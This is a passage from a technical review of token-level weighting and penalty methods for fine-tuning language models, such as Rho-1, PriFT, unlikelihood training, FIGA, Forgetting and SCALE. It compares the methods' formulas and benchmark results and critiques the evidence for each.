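The comparison separates "Canberra" from "Sydney", which the training model's own probability could not do. But it gives low scores to both "Sydney", which is wrong, and the full stop, which is merely familiar. The scores also depend entirely on the reference model. If that model reflected the popular misconception and gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.30, the excess loss would be 1.79 and the false word would probably be kept.

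With selection, TinyLlama averaged 38.1% on nine mathematics and science tests, against 21.6% with ordinary training on the same pages. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 66.2% and 55.8%. But the reference model was trained on half a billion tokens of curated and GPT-written mathematics, which the baselines were not trained on, even indirectly. In a separate experiment without high-quality reference data, the average gain was at most 3.3 points. The settings differed, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but I suspect that much of the gain in the first experiment comes from the curated text.

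*Rho-1* concerns continued pretraining, and its score still depends on the current state of the model in training. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, adapted the comparison to SFT and took the current state out. Their score is the loss of the starting model θ minus the loss of a better model θ′:

$$\text{Score}(y_t) = \ell(y_t; \theta) - \ell(y_t; \theta').$$

Tokens are ranked across the whole dataset and only a fixed share is kept, so an answer without any high-scoring token is removed entirely. The two models can differ in architecture but must split text into the same tokens.

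*Token Cleaning* uses the difference in loss between θ and θ′ to judge the tokens, which assumes that θ′ is the better model. Pang and colleagues state this assumption clearly, and the score measures quality only to the extent that it holds. Someone who trusted the tokens instead could use the same difference to judge the data that turned θ into θ′.

They also derive a bound on the error of training on all *M* tokens. With probability at least 1 − δ,

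$$\text{error} \le \eta + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log(4/\delta)}{M}},$$

where η is the share of tokens whose keep-or-drop label is wrong. Cleaning should lower η but leaves fewer tokens. With a million tokens and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.003. If the same bound held after cleaning and only 60% of the tokens remained, that term would rise to about 0.004, so cleaning would pay if it removed even a tenth of a percentage point of noise. That looks too generous. The derivation treats tokens as independent draws, and the tokens of one answer are nothing of the kind.

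A second version of the method doesn't need an existing better model. It fine-tunes the starting model on all tokens in one part of the data, uses the result to clean the next part, trains on that, and repeats. The model being trained therefore serves as its own reference, and its early mistakes can determine which tokens it is trained on later. The written description always uses the starting model for comparison, while the pseudocode compares successive versions, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose. *ssToken* (2025) goes further because a good reference model can be expensive or unavailable. It compares the current model with an earlier version of itself and adds a score based on attention.

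### A stronger teacher in self-play

A stronger model can also set the token weights when training compares two answers to each prompt. *Token-Level Self-Play with Importance-Aware Guidance for Large Language Models* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2025) does this within self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), using a method called SWIFT. In SPIN, as *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes it, the previous version of the model answers the prompts of an SFT dataset. Training then uses the DPO loss, with the dataset's demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. After each round, the newly trained model becomes the fixed reference for the next.

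SPIN's gains shrink from round to round. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), the score on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions marked out of 10, rose by 0.52 in the first round, 0.19 in the second and 0.13 in the third, to 6.78. Le and colleagues identify a problem that would contribute to this. As the model improves, its rejected answers contain more good tokens, but SPIN penalizes all the tokens alike. If the model now writes "Australia is a federation of six states, and its capital is Sydney.", only "Sydney" should be penalized.

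SWIFT estimates the importance of each token from the stronger teacher. Schematically, with *y* for the demonstration, *y′* for the model's attempt and π_old for the previous model, a token-weighted version of the SPIN loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \sum_t w_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)} - \sum_t w'_t \log \frac{\pi(y'_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'_t)} \right] \right).$$

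Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts. The formula omits the prompt and prefix to save space. Setting every weight to 1 gives SPIN. A weight in the second sum controls how strongly the loss lowers a token's probability, so a positive weight can discourage a token here, unlike in plain SFT.

SWIFT requires additional computation because the teacher has to process both answers, on top of SPIN's repeated rounds of generation. Le and colleagues report that SWIFT outperforms existing alignment methods and conventional distillation, in which a student model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. An experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with the claim about distillation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with weights from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, then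 added increasing amounts of the part of the distillation loss that concerns all the other tokens. The student did best with none of it, though the test left out two standard ingredients of distillation.

But a stronger teacher doesn't guarantee better weights. In the same study, a mathematics model improved the weights for a general base model only mildly, and a larger mathematics model was no better as a teacher for a smaller one than the smaller model's own frozen copy. A teacher can undervalue a sound step because it would have solved the problem another way, and it passes on its own factual mistakes.

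### A frozen copy of the starting model

PriFT replaces the teacher with the model's own state before fine-tuning. Its simpler form, PriFT-prob, gives each token a weight equal to the frozen copy's probability for it. Wang and colleagues saw that this favours easy positions, where the copy puts nearly all its probability on one word. Their other form, PriFT-mass, adds up the probability of every token that the copy finds no more likely than the demonstrated one:

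$$u_t = \sum_{v:\; \pi_0(v) \le \pi_0(y_t)} \pi_0(v), \qquad w_t = \mathbf{1}[u_t \ge 0.5],$$

where π₀ is the frozen copy. The copy's favourite token always has *u_t* = 1, even if its probability is modest.

PriFT requires one forward pass of the frozen copy over the data. A backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, so training for *E* epochs takes about as much computation as 3*E* forward passes. PriFT therefore adds about 1/(3*E*) to the training computation, which is a third for one epoch and a sixth for two. Storing the token weights in advance means the copy needn't occupy memory during training.

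On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 39.7% with PriFT-prob and 40.7% with PriFT-mass, compared with 23.5% for ordinary SFT. On programming tests, SFT lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 51.8% to 43.9%, while PriFT-prob raised it to 55.3%. These differences are large, but they don't show that the frozen copy identifies good tokens, and one of the paper's smaller experiments suggests that it doesn't.

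In that experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions and used the frozen copy to choose which tokens to train on. Keeping only the more probable half gave 30.6% accuracy, less than the 31.4% the model scored before fine-tuning. Keeping only the less probable half gave 35.7%, which is better than ordinary SFT (33.4%) and about the same as weighting every token by its probability (35.8%). If high probability marked good tokens, training on the more probable half should have given the higher accuracy.

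The frozen copy measures familiarity. Suppose it gives "Sydney" probability 0.6, "Canberra" 0.3 and "Melbourne" 0.1. A demonstration with "Sydney" gets weight 0.6 from PriFT-prob and 1 from PriFT-mass. One with "Canberra" gets 0.3 from PriFT-prob, and PriFT-mass ignores it because *u_t* is only 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PriFT-prob can hold back necessary learning in specialised domains, and offer PriFT-mass as the remedy. PriFT-mass did not help with fabricated drug doses in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*. It lowered the average log-probability per token of the doses being taught from −2.81 to −5.86, which makes those tokens about 21 times less likely than before training. Ordinary SFT raised the average to −1.09.

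### A frozen copy that has seen the answer

The frozen copy becomes more informative if it knows how the problem comes out. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, put privileged information *c*, such as the correct final answer to a mathematics problem, into the copy's prompt. The model in training never sees it. The token weight is

$$q_t = \pi_0(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) = \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \frac{\pi_0(c \mid x, y_{\le t})}{\pi_0(c \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

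The second form follows from Bayes' rule. Its first factor is PriFT-prob's weight, and the fraction divides the estimated probability of the right answer after the token by its estimated probability before the token. With "Canberra" in the prompt, the copy's probability for that word might rise from 0.3 to 0.95 and its probability for "Sydney" might fall from 0.6 to 0.02, so the outside information corrects the copy's error.

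It helps less with the steps leading to the answer, because the fraction only multiplies the old weight. For example, an unusual step with a probability of 0.01 that raises the chance of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8 gets a weight of 0.01 × (0.8/0.2) = 0.04, while a routine "the" with a probability of 0.99 and no effect on the outcome keeps its weight of 0.99. A variant called SPFT-SR gives weight 0 to every token whose *q_t* is at or below the average for its answer, which would usually remove the unusual step.

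On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on 10,000 problems, the method averaged 42.7% over five benchmarks, compared with 38.7% for PriFT and 33.9% for ordinary SFT. On Qwen3-8B-Base, SPFT-SR scored highest at 49.7%, followed by PriFT at 48.6% and the plain version at 47.8%. So knowing the answer helped a good deal on one model but not reliably on the other. The method takes about as much computation as PriFT, since the copy still makes one pass over each answer, but it also requires a known outcome.

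Programming problems have no short answer to show the copy, so Hu and colleagues showed it a summary of the algorithm, data structures and boundary conditions, extracted from the reference code. With a small coding model, this gave 59.7% on average, compared with 57.7% for the full reference code and 56.5% for unit tests. The full code probably does worse because the copy can read the next token from its prompt. It then gives nearly every token a high probability, whether or not the token matters, so the weights become closer to the equal weights of ordinary SFT.

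### Changing a token and checking the answer

The Bayes fraction estimates how much a token matters to the outcome. One can also test this directly by changing the token. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts with solutions that the model itself writes, always picking its most probable token, and keeps those that reach the right answer. At each position *t* it then substitutes the model's second choice, third choice and so on up to the *k*-th, and lets the model finish each altered solution. Write *F* = 1 if a finished solution is correct and 0 if not. The token is critical if every reasonable alternative leads to failure:

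$$w_t = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad F(\tilde Y_t^{(j)}, A) = 0 \;\text{ for all } j = 2, \dots, k,$$

where *A* is the correct answer and Ỹ the solution with the *j*-th choice at position *t*. Fine-tuning then concentrates on the critical tokens.

This needs by far the most compute of the automatic signals. For a 300-token solution and two alternatives per position, the model generates 600 continuations. If they average 150 tokens, that makes 90,000 generated tokens to label 300. The method tests all positions in parallel for a given *j*, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

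Noise can cause tokens to be mislabeled in both directions. Suppose a continuation fails one time in five for reasons unrelated to the substitution. Two independent failures then coincide 4% of the time, enough to mark about 12 harmless tokens in the 300 as critical. A single harmless synonym can also cause an important token to be marked unimportant. If a solution needs the number 12 at some point and the second choice is "twelve", the altered solution succeeds and the number counts as unimportant. The same happens if the model makes a real error and then corrects it.

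The procedure also cannot find wrong tokens to discourage, because it examines only successful solutions. Every token in those solutions was already the model's first choice, so training on the critical ones only makes them more probable. That may well help when the model samples its answers, but if the model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" would never enter its training data.

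### The role a token plays

In some kinds of text, the important tokens are easy to find by the job they do. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* uses a set of questions on housing law in which citations hold 81% of the supervised tokens and the yes-or-no answers only 5%. Its class-balanced loss averages first within each of *K* classes and then across them:

$$L_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{c} \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{t \in c} -\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

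where *n_c* is the number of tokens in class *c*. Answers, citations and prose each get a third of the total weight. Compared with ordinary SFT, an answer token counts about 6.7 times as much, a citation token 0.4 times and a prose token 2.4 times. A second version gives every unbroken span the same total, however long it is.

The experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 1,176 legal facts about which the model had no confident belief, and included several of the other signals as baselines. The answer score is the chance that the model ranks a true "yes" above a true "no" on the same question, so guessing gives 0.5. The citation score is how often the model ranks the right citation above nine others.

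| Training | Answers | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.652 | 0.988 |
| Rho-1 | 0.595 | 0.948 |
| PriFT-prob | 0.644 | 0.845 |
| PriFT-mass | 0.601 | 0.603 |
| Loss on the answer alone | 0.768 | 0.379 |
| Balanced by class | 0.760 | 0.983 |
| Balanced by span | 0.769 | 0.972 |

Models trained with Rho-1 or PriFT learned the answers less well here than with ordinary SFT, though this partly depends on the model. On Llama 3.1-8B, Rho-1 scored 0.675 and PriFT-prob 0.670, compared with 0.630 for SFT. Balancing reached about 0.75 or more on both models. Training on the answer alone taught the facts equally well but ruined the citations. This may also be a risk for methods such as SFTKey, which Yu and colleagues describe as masking the whole chain of reasoning and training only on the final answer.

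Grouping tokens correctly seems to matter more than exactly how the groups are balanced. SFT-GO, an earlier method that emphasises whichever group currently has the highest loss, scored 0.630 with its own word-frequency groups and 0.756 with the legal roles. Randomly positioned groups of matching size recovered at most 9% of the gain from balancing.

When the format is fixed, token roles are very easy to identify. *SWIFT* (2024), which describes a fine-tuning toolkit unrelated to the self-play method of the same name, lists hand-set weights for training agents, with 3 for tool names and arguments and 2 for the label "Observation:". A wrong tool name would also get a weight of 3, and balancing by role likewise strengthens false statements as readily as true ones. In one of the group-balanced experiments, the researchers altered values in real eviction statutes and trained on the false versions.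 After balanced training, Qwen3.5-9B-Base ranked the false value above the true one on about 95% of the test items, compared with 13% before.

### Marking spans directly

An annotator can mark "Sydney" as false, and a program can turn the mark into a weight of 0 or less. The program has to map the marked characters to tokens and decide whether a token that is only partly inside the marked span counts as marked. Human annotation is expensive because someone competent has to read every answer closely. A language model can do the marking instead, with about one call per example.

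Language models are better at labeling roles than at grading. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, a language model's role labels preserved 85% of the gain from the true roles, but almost none of it on texts where a wrong label was also plausible. In the FIGA experiments, ChatGPT's word-by-word scores did worse than simple edit distance. None of the experiments in this section used marks made by people. The argument for human marks is that a person who knows the subject can supply a fact that no model in the pipeline has. But people will also miss fluent falsehoods, disagree about where an error begins, and mark the wrong conclusion instead of the premise that led to it.

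### Quality, importance and familiarity

Only an annotator's judgement of correctness measures quality directly. A reference model or teacher measures it indirectly, to the extent that the model is right, and the resulting weight also reflects what the student has yet to learn. Privileged information adds some evidence of quality to a weight that otherwise measures familiarity. Substitution tests and roles measure importance, and PriFT measures familiarity alone.

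| Signal | Information needed | Range of weights | Typical error | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models' losses (Rho-1, Token Cleaning) | A better reference model | 0 or 1 | Keeps errors that the reference model shares | Quality at second hand, mixed with novelty |
| Teacher's weights (SWIFT) | A stronger model and the student's own answers | Graded; the direction depends on which answer holds the token | Undervalues sound steps that the teacher would not take | Importance, and quality at second hand |
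| Frozen copy (PriFT) | The starting model | 0 to 1, or exactly 0 or 1 | Drops correct but unfamiliar facts | Familiarity |
| Frozen copy with privileged information | The starting model and a known outcome | 0 to 1; SPFT-SR has no fixed upper limit | Gives unusual but decisive steps little weight | Familiarity, with some evidence of quality |
| Substitution test | A checkable answer and many continuations | 0 or 1 | Overlooks a decisive token that has a synonym | Importance |
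| Role (Group-Balanced SFT) | A fixed format or a labeller | Positive | Strengthens false answers as much as true ones | Importance |
| Marked spans | A competent annotator | Any, including negative | Marks where an error shows instead of where it began | Quality, if the marks judge correctness |

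## What happens when bad tokens get negative weights?

Once an annotator or a program has marked "Sydney" as wrong, training code can ignore the word or give it a negative weight. Ignoring it leaves the word's probability roughly unchanged. A negative weight lowers the probability, but the simplest form of this penalty is strongest when the probability is already close to zero.

### A penalty with no floor

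Write *p* for the probability that the model gives to the penalised token and β for the strength of the penalty. FIGA adds β log *p* to the loss for tokens that the editor removed. The gradient on the logits is the ordinary one with its sign reversed:

$$\frac{\partial(\beta \log p)}{\partial z_y} = \beta(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial(\beta \log p)}{\partial z_k} = -\beta\,\pi_k \quad \text{for } k \neq y.$$

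The downward push of β(1 − *p*) grows as the token becomes less likely, and the loss has no lower bound, so the model never reaches a point where the push stops.

An older loss avoids this. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, penalise unwanted tokens with −log(1 − *p*). The derivative of *p* with respect to its own logit is *p*(1 − *p*), and the derivative of −log(1 − *p*) with respect to *p* is 1/(1 − *p*). Multiplying the two gives

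$$\frac{\partial(-\log(1-p))}{\partial z_y} = p, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log(1-p))}{\partial z_k} = -\frac{p\,\pi_k}{1-p}.$$

The push on the penalised logit is now *p*, which fades as the token becomes unlikely, and the loss bottoms out at 0. With β = 1, the two penalties compare as follows:

| Probability *p* | Loss, log *p* | Downward push, 1 − *p* | Loss, −log(1 − *p*) | Downward push, *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
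| 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With a weight of −1, the logarithmic penalty pushes a bad token's logit down with a gradient of size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The push is therefore close to zero when the model is confident in the mistake and close to its maximum when the model would produce the token once in a hundred tries. In the second case, the push is 0.99, but it can lower the token's probability by at most one percentage point. The update also changes parameters that the model uses in other contexts, so it can do damage there while achieving almost nothing in this one.

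Negative token weights and unlikelihood push the logits in the same direction and differ only in how hard they push. Unlikelihood has the same gradient as a token weight of −*p*/(1 − *p*) under a stop-gradient, where *p* is the model's probability for the token. This weight is −9 at *p* = 0.9 and about −0.01 at *p* = 0.01. Whether unlikelihood penalises a token therefore depends on a judgement about that token, and the strength of the penalty depends on the model's confidence in it.

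### What unlikelihood training was for

Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always picked its most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Its next-token predictions also used about 40% fewer distinct tokens than the real text. They attributed this to the likelihood objective, which fits the whole distribution and places little emphasis on which token is ranked highest.

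Unlikelihood training keeps the ordinary loss on the demonstrated token and adds an unlikelihood loss for a set of "negative candidates" at the same position. A candidate can be any token in the vocabulary, so the training text need not contain the mistake. For repetition, the obvious candidates are tokens that have already appeared, which a program can list without an annotator. A second version penalises tokens in the model's own continuations, to counter exposure bias. Both versions reduced repetition while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, held steady.

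Falsehood and contradiction are harder to detect than repetition, so the method needs someone to supply examples of them. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* extends the loss to dialogue and finds that collecting examples of what a model should not say improves its logical consistency. Such examples are an external quality signal, whereas a list of repeated words is closer to a rule of style.

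### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities sum to 1, so any probability that "Sydney" loses must go to other tokens. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, show that the most likely alternative gains probability, while the others can lose it along with the penalised token. They call this the squeezing effect.

It follows from the gradient. After a small step of size η, the logit of an alternative *k* has risen by ηβπ_k. The softmax then rescales all the probabilities, and the net result is

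$$\Delta \log \pi_k \approx \eta\beta\,\Big(\pi_k + p - \sum_j \pi_j^2\Big).$$

The sum of squared probabilities is the chance that two independent draws from the model would give the same token, so it is large when the model concentrates its probability on few tokens. An alternative token gains probability only if its own probability plus that of the penalised token exceeds this sum. The most probable alternative always meets this condition, but a less probable one does not when the distribution is peaked and the penalised token was already unlikely.

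For example, suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01 to four cities. In one case, Sydney has probability 0.70. In the other, Melbourne has 0.70 and Sydney has 0.01. In both cases, the logarithmic penalty is applied to "Sydney" once with ηβ = 1, a very large step that makes the effect visible.

| Token | Sydney likely: before | After | Sydney unlikely: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
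| Sydney (penalised) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Canberra | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Melbourne | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Perth | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

In the first case the penalty works as intended, and "Canberra" gains the most probability. In the second, "Sydney" loses less than one percentage point, but "Melbourne", another wrong answer, gains ten, most of them from "Canberra". An unlikelihood step of the same size would leave "Canberra" at 0.199 and "Melbourne" at 0.701, because its push on such an unlikely token is only 0.01.

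Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect for logistic regression and use it to explain why long DPO training on answers the model didn't write tends to lower the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers. None of the related answers they tracked gained probability either. In their account, the lost probability goes to whatever output the model already gave the highest probability, which may be a repeated phrase. Squeezing is worst when the penalised answer has low probability, as answers written by people or other models usually do. Penalising the model's own recent answers is safer, since the model must have given them fairly high probability to produce them. They add that real training, with positive and negative pushes across whole sequences, is more complicated than their single-token analysis.

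Later work tries to control this effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which concerns models that handle both images and text, traces it to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already finds implausible. DPO already shrinks the update once a pair is well separated, but the paper finds that this is often not enough to suppress updates from easy negatives. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning and derives a score for each token that identifies harmful ones before the update.

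FIGA's corrections partly protect against the squeeze, because a positive weight on "Canberra" after the same prefix outweighs it. This can help only at the first edit, where the two answers still share a prefix.

### FIGA with more penalties and with none

FIGA penalises a removed token only if its negative log-likelihood is below 0.6, which means a probability above e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. Guo and colleagues want to penalise poor tokens that the model is fairly confident in producing, and they note that training on negative examples is often unstable. They also tested versions without the filter, with the filter reversed, and without the penalty.

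| Removed tokens that FIGA penalises | Reward score | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average of all seven measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above about 0.55 | 4.62 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 34.9 |
| None (β = 0) | 4.61 | 41.0 | 37.0 | 34.2 |
| Probability of about 0.55 or less | 3.80 | 30.2 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| All | 3.01 | 28.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |

Penalising every removed token lowered the average score by 6.8 points, leaving it below the 31.7 that Alpaca averaged before any further training. MMLU offers four options per question, so a score of 28.1 is close to the 25 expected from guessing. Excessive caution about a few phrases would not cause such a loss of general knowledge. The two damaged models did better on CrowS-Pairs, which counts how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart, but a model that chooses at random also gets a good score on that test.

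The filter's cut-off fits the arithmetic of squeezing. Every token that passes FIGA's filter has a probability *p* of at least one half. In that range, the sum of the squared probabilities can't exceed *p*, so penalising the token with a small step raises the probability of every alternative. With β = 0.5, the filter also caps the push on a penalised logit at about 0.23, whereas an unlikely token would get nearly 0.5 without the filter. Guo and colleagues chose the threshold without this argument. Their ablation found the damage where the argument predicts it, but doesn't prove the argument, since the groups of tokens may also differ in number and in how often the edit-distance program mislabelled them.

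The effect also depends on whether the filter uses the current model's probabilities or those from before training. If it uses current probabilities, the penalty stops once a token falls below 0.55, so "Sydney" would still have a substantial probability unless the positive term pushed it lower. If it uses probabilities from before training, the penalty keeps pushing the token's probability down even after it falls below 0.55.

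The well-filtered penalty raises FIGA's average by only 0.7 points over no penalty, and the whole gain comes from TruthfulQA. On the other six measures, both versions average 33.7. Penalising confident mistakes may well help a model to rank true options above popular falsehoods, but a five-point gain on one multiple-choice test is weak evidence for that. A careless penalty can lower the average substantially. A variant that let the reward scores set the size of both the encouragement and the penalty averaged 33.4, which is below the no-penalty version by about ten times the gain from the well-filtered penalty.

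### Penalising 30% of the data

Shen and colleagues argue in their position paper that training must push a model away from hallucinations, because ignoring them is not enough. The strongest published results for that view come from *Forgetting* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025). Its method penalises nearly a third of the tokens in ordinary fine-tuning data, without using corrections or an annotator.

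They first fine-tune a copy of the base model on a separate sample of the data. Each training token then gets the same score as in *Token Cleaning*, with the copy as the better model. The top 70% of tokens are positive, and training penalises the remaining 30%:

$$L = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{positive}}(-\log p)\; -\; \lambda \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{\text{negative}}(-\log p).$$

The coefficient λ rises linearly from 0 to about 0.25 over the run. The loss is averaged separately over positive and negative tokens, and there are fewer negative tokens, so by the end of the run each negative token has a weight of about −0.58 relative to a positive token's weight of 1 (0.25 × 0.7/0.3). This is close to FIGA's −0.5.

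The tests cover truthfulness, yes-or-no questions, logic, multilingual question answering and arithmetic word problems. "Ignoring" means giving the low-scoring tokens weight 0. Here 50% of tokens are kept, the share that worked best for this method. The figures are averages over the five tests and three training runs.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary SFT | Ignoring | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
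| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 27.6 | 30.4 | 32.4 | 34.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 37.4 | 46.9 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 42.7 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 59.3 |

The fairest test of the penalty uses the same token selection with and without it. On the 3B model, with 70% of tokens positive in both cases, Forgetting scored 52.18 and ignoring the remaining tokens scored 48.39. Penalising whole low-scoring examples instead of tokens scored 48.27. On a different set of tests, Taheri and colleagues also report gains over ignoring of 5.33 points on Qwen2.5-3B and 3.56 on GPT-Neo-2.7B. The effect is much larger than FIGA's 0.7 points and is consistent across models.

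The effect of the penalty is less clear. The score measures whether fine-tuning on similar data made a token more predictable, and a correct but unusual fact can score as badly as an error. If the sample never mentioned Australia, "Canberra" may be no more predictable to the copy than before, and training would then penalise the right answer. Taheri and colleagues infer from the gain that the penalised tokens contain a lot of noise, but this treats the penalty's success as evidence that the labels are right. They also describe forgetting as a form of regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. This explanation is more believable because it doesn't require 30% of the tokens to be bad. The labels come from two versions of one model and the weight changes throughout the run, although Shen and colleagues list the method among those that use external labels,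 with a weight of −1.

The benchmark gains are also uneven. On the 3B model, about half the lead over ignoring bad tokens comes from the multilingual test, TydiQA, which scores word overlap with a reference answer and so can reward a change in format. Before fine-tuning, the 8B model solved 12.9% of the arithmetic problems and the much smaller 3B model solved 31.2%, a gap that can hardly reflect their ability to do arithmetic. Taheri and colleagues also tuned the schedule of λ on the benchmarks they report, while ignoring bad tokens involves no such schedule.

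The best constant λ they tried was 0.0001, which raised the 3B average from 48.78 to 49.59. At that value a penalised token counts less than 1/4,000 as much as a positive one, so the penalty seems unlikely to have caused the gain. The rising schedule averages about 0.125 and did much better, at 52.18. Perhaps penalties hurt early in training and help late, once the model has learned the task. Testing more constant values, and penalties that start late in training, would show whether that is right.

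Forgetting doesn't filter out unlikely tokens, but it didn't collapse as FIGA did without such a filter. Several features of its set-up probably limit the damage. Training lasts one epoch and uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The learning rate falls while λ rises, so the penalty's absolute strength peaks about halfway through. Forgetting also keeps the ordinary positive loss on 70% of the tokens, whereas FIGA gives unchanged text no weight and so has little to stop the model from drifting. The loss still has no lower bound, and performance dropped sharply when 60% of the tokens were penalised. Taheri and colleagues also warn that results get worse when the set of negative tokens is small, and they tested no models above 13 billion parameters.

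### Reversing an update after training

Li and colleagues agree that bad updates sometimes need reversing but propose to do it after fine-tuning. Their starting point is the proposition that non-negative weights cannot reverse the push towards a demonstrated token. With a fixed weight *w* ≥ 0, one step moves the logits at that position in the direction

$$w\,(e_y - \pi).$$

The demonstrated token's component is *w*(1 − *p*), which is never negative, and every other component is −*w*π_k, which is never positive. The demonstrated token's logit therefore rises or stays the same relative to every other token's logit.

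The limit they set on this claim follows from the shared parameters, through which the logits at position *t* also respond to training at every other position *s*:

$$\Delta z_t \approx \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_s w_s\, K_t K_s^{\top} (e_{y_s} - \pi_s),$$

where *N* is the number of positions and *K_t* is the matrix of derivatives of the logits at *t* with respect to the parameters. The product *K_t K_s*ᵀ describes how an update at *s* carries over to *t*, and it need not preserve signs. A model can thus unlearn "Sydney" while training only on other tokens with positive weights. The simplest way is to train on a sentence that says "Canberra". The proposition also leaves out methods such as Forgetting, which subtract a loss. It is a true statement about one term, and it matters in practice only when the data contain the error without its correction.

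Their alternative, SCALE, begins with ordinary SFT using LoRA. It then freezes both the original weights *W* and the learned correction Δ*W*, and puts an adjustable gate λ on the correction in each module of the network:

$$u = W h + \lambda\, \Delta W h,$$

where *h* is the module's input and *u* its output. A gate of 1 keeps what SFT learned and a gate of 0 switches it off. A negative gate reverses it, and a gate above 1 exaggerates it. A small linear function of *h* sets λ, so the gate can differ from token to token. Reversal is well defined here because the update is finished and has a fixed direction. It also has limits, since λ stays within a chosen range, unlike the logarithmic penalty.

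SCALE trains its gates to lower the entropy of the model's predictions, which makes the model more decisive, but it uses no evidence about which tokens are wrong. Li and colleagues justify this with a simple case of two options, right and wrong. If the right one is ahead, lower entropy means more probability for it, so the gates strengthen helpful contributions and weaken harmful ones. If the wrong one is ahead, they do the opposite. Suppose that SFT has raised the logit of "Sydney" relative to "Canberra" by 1, and that "Sydney" now has a probability of 0.65 between the two. A gate of −1 would reverse the error by bringing "Sydney" down to 0.20. But from a gate of 1, entropy falls as the gate rises, so training would amplify the error instead. At a gate of 2, "Sydney" reaches 0.83.

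SCALE's results on mathematics are strong. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 37.84% with SCALE, 32.81% with DFT and 15.47% with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. The 7B model averaged 43.60%, 37.52% and 21.93%, respectively. However, these SCALE scores come from the best of 42 gate ranges, which Li and colleagues selected using the test benchmarks. A repeat over three seeds gave 37.83 ± 0.20 for the smaller model, which shows that the result is stable. But the repeat used the same gate range as the headline score, so it still benefits from selection on the test benchmarks.

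Reversal contributed to performance. When Li and colleagues set all negative gates to 0 in the trained models, the 1.5B model's average dropped from 37.05% to 20.10%, and the 7B model's from 42.52% to 33.37%. A gate trained without reversal might have adapted better than one clipped afterwards. For programming, with gates between −3 and 3, the same change raised the share of problems solved from 49.80% to 52.64%, so reversal hurt performance there.

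About 39% of the gate values in the 1.5B mathematics model and 44% in the 7B model were negative, far too many for the gates to be picking out only the occasional false word. Each gate rescales everything that SFT taught a module at that position, so SCALE can't reverse the learning of "Sydney" while keeping the grammar or format learned alongside it. An annotator's mark on the wrong word is more precise, although training on it still needs a penalty that fades.

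## Can the model's own confidence stand in for quality?

A pretrained model often assigns low probability to a factual error or an arbitrary phrasing in a demonstration, because its training data included many texts on subjects such as Australia and many ways to set out a solution. Training code already computes this probability, so weighting each token by it requires no annotator, corrected answer or second model. But a model also assigns low probability to what it hasn't yet learned, so this weighting also reduces the influence of the new material that fine-tuning is largely meant to teach.

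*InfoSFT* argues that methods that filter out or down-weight unlikely data often suppress the behaviour the model still needs to learn. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) goes further and gives a token more weight the lower its probability under the base model before fine-tuning, because a low probability reveals a gap in the model's abilities.

### Evidence that unlikely tokens matter less

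In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a token's probability tracks its importance. They compared several reference answers to the same questions and used Gemini-3-Pro, a Google language model, to label each token as core (essential to the reasoning) or trivial (replaceable wording). They took the probabilities from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Core tokens clustered at high probabilities, while trivial tokens had a long tail at low probabilities, where they outnumbered core tokens. In a statistical test, the chance of so large a difference arising by accident was one in a million.

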